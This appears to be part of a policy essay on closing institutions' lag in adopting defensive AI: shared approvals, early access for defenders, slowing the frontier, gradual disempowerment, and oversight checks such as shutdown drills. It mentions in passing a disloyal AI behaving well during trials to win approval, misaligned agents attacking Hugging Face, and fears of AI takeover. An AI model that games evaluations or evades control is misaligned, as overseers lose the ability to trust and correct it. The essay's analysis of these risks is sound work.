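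### Shortening the lag before a crisis

The most direct remedy is to do the slow work early. Vaintrob recommends that agencies hire technical staff, agree on standard contract terms and reuse one another's approvals. Current procurement reforms already do some of this.

Suppose ten agencies each spend three months checking the same tool, for a total of 30 months of work. If nine of them could reuse the first agency's approval and spend only two weeks on local checks, the total would fall to about seven months. But if the first agency missed a flaw, all ten would have it. Shared approvals therefore need a more careful first check and a quick way to withdraw the approval everywhere.

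In the earlier example, a federal department that already had the money needed about six months to start using a tool, even with a fast security review. If it had also signed the contract, inherited an approval and trained its staff on the previous version, it might need only one month. At a 4-month doubling time, saving five months would shrink its capability gap by a factor of about 2.4.

Preparation costs money even if no crisis comes. A standby team needs salaries or retainers, regular practice and up-to-date clearances. It also needs safeguards that people will still use under pressure. Vaintrob warns that agencies tend to drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when they need them most. During an attack, a hospital might skip a 40-page risk form, but it would probably keep an automatic record of everything its AI does, because keeping the record takes no effort.

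### How Covid-19 vaccines arrived within a year

A new vaccine often takes about ten years to develop, but emergency programmes produced Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March, and the US regulator authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December.

The government and the companies saved time mainly by doing things in parallel. Factories began making vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. In July, months before the vaccine was ready, the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, provided the regulator allowed their use. Once Pfizer applied, the regulator took three weeks to decide.

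Testing on people was much harder to speed up. Pfizer's main trial enrolled about 44,000 volunteers, and the regulator wanted at least half of them followed for two months after their last dose. Extra money could not shorten that wait. Distribution was slow too. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then.

Much of the preparation had happened long before. Scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and the technology behind the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines. Congress had created a procedure for emergency authorisation in 2004. The government also backed six possible vaccines that used three different methods, so one failure would not have ended the programme.

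An emergency programme for defensive AI could copy most of this. It could sign contracts early, pay several suppliers and train staff while the tests are still running. It should also expect trouble at the last step, when thousands of hospitals have to install the tool.

A trial is less reliable for an AI than for a vaccine. A disloyal AI might behave well during the trial to win approval, and its supplier may replace the tested model within months, whereas a vaccine stays the same. So an institution that adopts AI in an emergency should keep testing it after approval and limit what it can do until the results are in.

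### Giving defenders a head start

Another remedy is to give defenders each new capability before anyone else gets it. In 2026, AI companies mostly chose these defenders themselves. A government could instead require companies, before selling a model that is unusually good at exploiting software flaws, to offer it to security agencies, makers of widely used software, and teams that protect hospitals and water companies.

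A head start works only if defenders can finish their repairs in time. Suppose they get 90 days. Verizon's figures suggest that the median organisation takes 43 days to install an urgent fix, which leaves 47 days to find the flaw, write the fix and test it. Even if defenders met that deadline, half of the organisations would still be exposed when the 90 days ended. An agency that needed six months to start using the model would miss the head start entirely.

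The evidence so far is mixed. Mozilla was able to repair the flaws Mythos found before releasing its browser, but open-source maintainers have fallen far behind on the flaws Anthropic reports to them. Early access should therefore come with money for people who can check and repair what the AI finds.

A longer wait before public release might give defenders more time to prepare. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is 6 to 7 months behind American AI, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model back for six months, their followers would also get access to it six months later. Defenders with access from the start might then have about a year before a rival matched it, instead of 6 to 7 months. They would have less time if the followers learned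 mainly from stolen secrets or published research, which a delay in release wouldn't stop.

Giving selected defenders early access would make small organisations wait longer for good tools. Another problem is who selects the defenders. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, objected in September that a few companies can't solve AI safety behind closed doors, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* He had good reason to object, because his company had needed an open-weight model to investigate a break-in. Early access, like any restricted release, also offers little protection if the new model itself goes rogue.

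### Slowing the frontier

The remaining remedy is to slow the improvement of the best models so that institutions have time to catch up. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. They wanted the option to slow down, not an immediate pause. Each company is under pressure not to slow down alone because it would lose ground to competitors, but all of them might prefer to slow down together.

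According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies might have to pace AI development so that society has time to "harden" around its new capabilities.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies continue training models but spend more time making them safe. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek a global agreement. He argued for this because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

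Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them to improve alignment. The extra time would also help slow institutions. In the formula for the capability gap, doubling the frontier's doubling time has the same effect as halving an institution's lag, but a slower frontier helps every institution, including those that would never reform. The table compares the remedies for an institution 18 months behind, assuming that the doubling time is now 4 months.

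| Change | Gap | Who benefits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | Nobody | None |
| The institution halves its lag | 4.8 | Institutions that prepare | Staff, money and shared mistakes |
| The institution gets each model three months earlier | 13 | Chosen defenders | Others wait longer |
| The frontier improves half as fast | 4.8 | Everyone | Benefits such as new medicines arrive later |
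| The frontier stops for six months, once | 8, then 23 again within 18 months | Everyone, for a while | Benefits arrive up to six months later |
| The institution halves its lag and the frontier improves half as fast | 2.2 | Institutions that prepare | Both sets of costs |

The third row assumes that the institution starts using the model three months sooner, which will happen only if lack of access was causing the delay. The rows about the frontier assume that every leading company complies and that institutions don't slow their own adoption in response. If a hospital responded to slower progress by postponing its next purchase, its lag would grow and cancel some of the benefit.

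### Objections to the companies' plan

Many critics distrusted the people proposing the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether AI companies should police themselves, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei also wanted an exemption from competition law, because agreements between rivals to hold back their products may be illegal. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call this request "a ruse". Altman said companies could start improving safety without waiting for an exemption.

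David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, said that companies that don't want to build superintelligence can simply agree not to. He added in Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) that large companies can absorb the costs of Amodei's rules, but the makers of small, specialised models can't. His second argument is stronger, because if one company stopped alone, the main effect would be that it lost customers to a rival. A law could spare small companies by covering only the most capable models, though safety advocates also worry about small models because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

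Even if these suspicions are correct, a slowdown could still help defenders. But the suspicions are good reasons for governments and independent evaluators, rather than the companies, to set the limits.

The fear that China would overtake the United States is more serious. The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* suspected that the plan was meant "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or methods would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese companies are short of chips and would have less new American work to learn from. Nobody has tried such limits, so this is only an estimate, but it weakens the claim that a slowdown is pointless without China's agreement.

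### What has happened since September

Outside evaluation has made the most progress. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal systems comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

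Slowing down has gone less far. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and related work, and that the company had dealt with more than 18,000 of its own security weaknesses. That is a sensible use of the time, but even if progress had stopped everywhere for six weeks, the gap for an institution 18 months behind would have fallen only from 23 to about 18.

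Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government be able to block dangerous training or releases. The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Yet eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement. The leading companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House.

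In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His proposed slowdown would give institutions more time, but it faces the same problem, because a government has to act fairly quickly to bring it about.

### Losing control without a rogue AI

Faster adoption could also go wrong even if every AI does what its users ask. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly lose control of the economy, culture and government because these would no longer depend on people.

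Governments look after their citizens to win elections, but also because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers and officials can also refuse a terrible order. If AI did most of this work and taxes on AI companies funded the government, citizens could still vote, but the government would lose little by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to states funded by oil, which often depend less on their citizens and listen to them less.

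This can happen even if no AI seeks power. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. People also can't count on one institution to protect them from another. If a government taxed AI profits and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would rely for income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

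A hospital might go the same way on a smaller scale. It lets AI plan the operating theatres, then the nurses' shifts, then the budget, and waiting times fall at each step. Ten years later, the director still signs the plan every Monday, but nobody at the hospital would know how to write a different one if patients wanted the hospital to work differently.

This is a serious objection to the idea that institutions should defend themselves by adopting AI as fast as possible. They might keep out every rogue AI and still suffer the loss of influence that Adam Bales calls disenfranchisement.

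The best reply to such scenarios is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises them for including only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out protest, political conflict and changes of mind. He points out that what people do about a technology depends on what they believe about it, much as a healthy bank can collapse because its customers expect it to. Fear of losing control could therefore change events long before anyone lost it. The employees' letter and Australia's planned AI law are early examples.

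Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might notice, but doubt that they could coordinate. Companies that profit from AI can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Jedlička makes a smooth slide into powerlessness seem unlikely, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He expects major conflicts and reversals, which could be dangerous in themselves.

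Slow adoption gives people more time to resist, but if they refuse AI altogether, power moves to whoever does use it, as Vaintrob describes. Kulveit and colleagues don't recommend refusal either. Their proposals include AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and limits on how much AI may own or decide. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries will gain by evading them. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

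### Help without handing over decisions

As a rough rule, AI used for defence adds capacity without taking control when people choose the goal, can check the result, and could still do the essential work without it. Many of the most useful defensive tasks meet this standard.

| Job | What the AI does | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Searches the code and tests each flaw on a spare machine | Deciding which fixes to install and when |
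| Investigating a break-in | Reads the logs and reconstructs what happened | Deciding whom to tell and what to shut down |
| Buying a new tool | Drafts the request and compares the offers | Choosing the supplier |
| Rehearsing an emergency | Plays the attacker | Running the hospital by hand during the exercise |
| Stopping an intruder at night | Disconnects laptops under a written rule | Writing the rule and reversing mistakes |

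The last job is the hardest to justify, because the AI acts before anyone can check. It is acceptable as long as the action is easy to undo and somebody reviews the rule. Letting an AI decide which patients to treat first during an attack would not be acceptable, because that choice is about whose needs matter most and nobody can reverse it afterward.

A person's signature on an AI's recommendation is weak evidence that the person is still making the decision. Suppose a hospital manager approves all 500 recommendations an AI makes in a month. The recommendations may all be good, or the manager may have stopped reading them. The hospital could find out by slipping in ten plainly wrong recommendations and seeing whether the manager approves those too, which would mean the AI is making the decisions.

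Hospitals can also switch an AI off for a day to see whether the staff can cope. Vaintrob recommends backup systems and qualified people who can step in when automation fails. Shutdown exercises take working time, and a company in a highly competitive market might skip them to save money, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. A public hospital has less reason to skip them, and it needs the practice anyway in case an attacker disables the AI.
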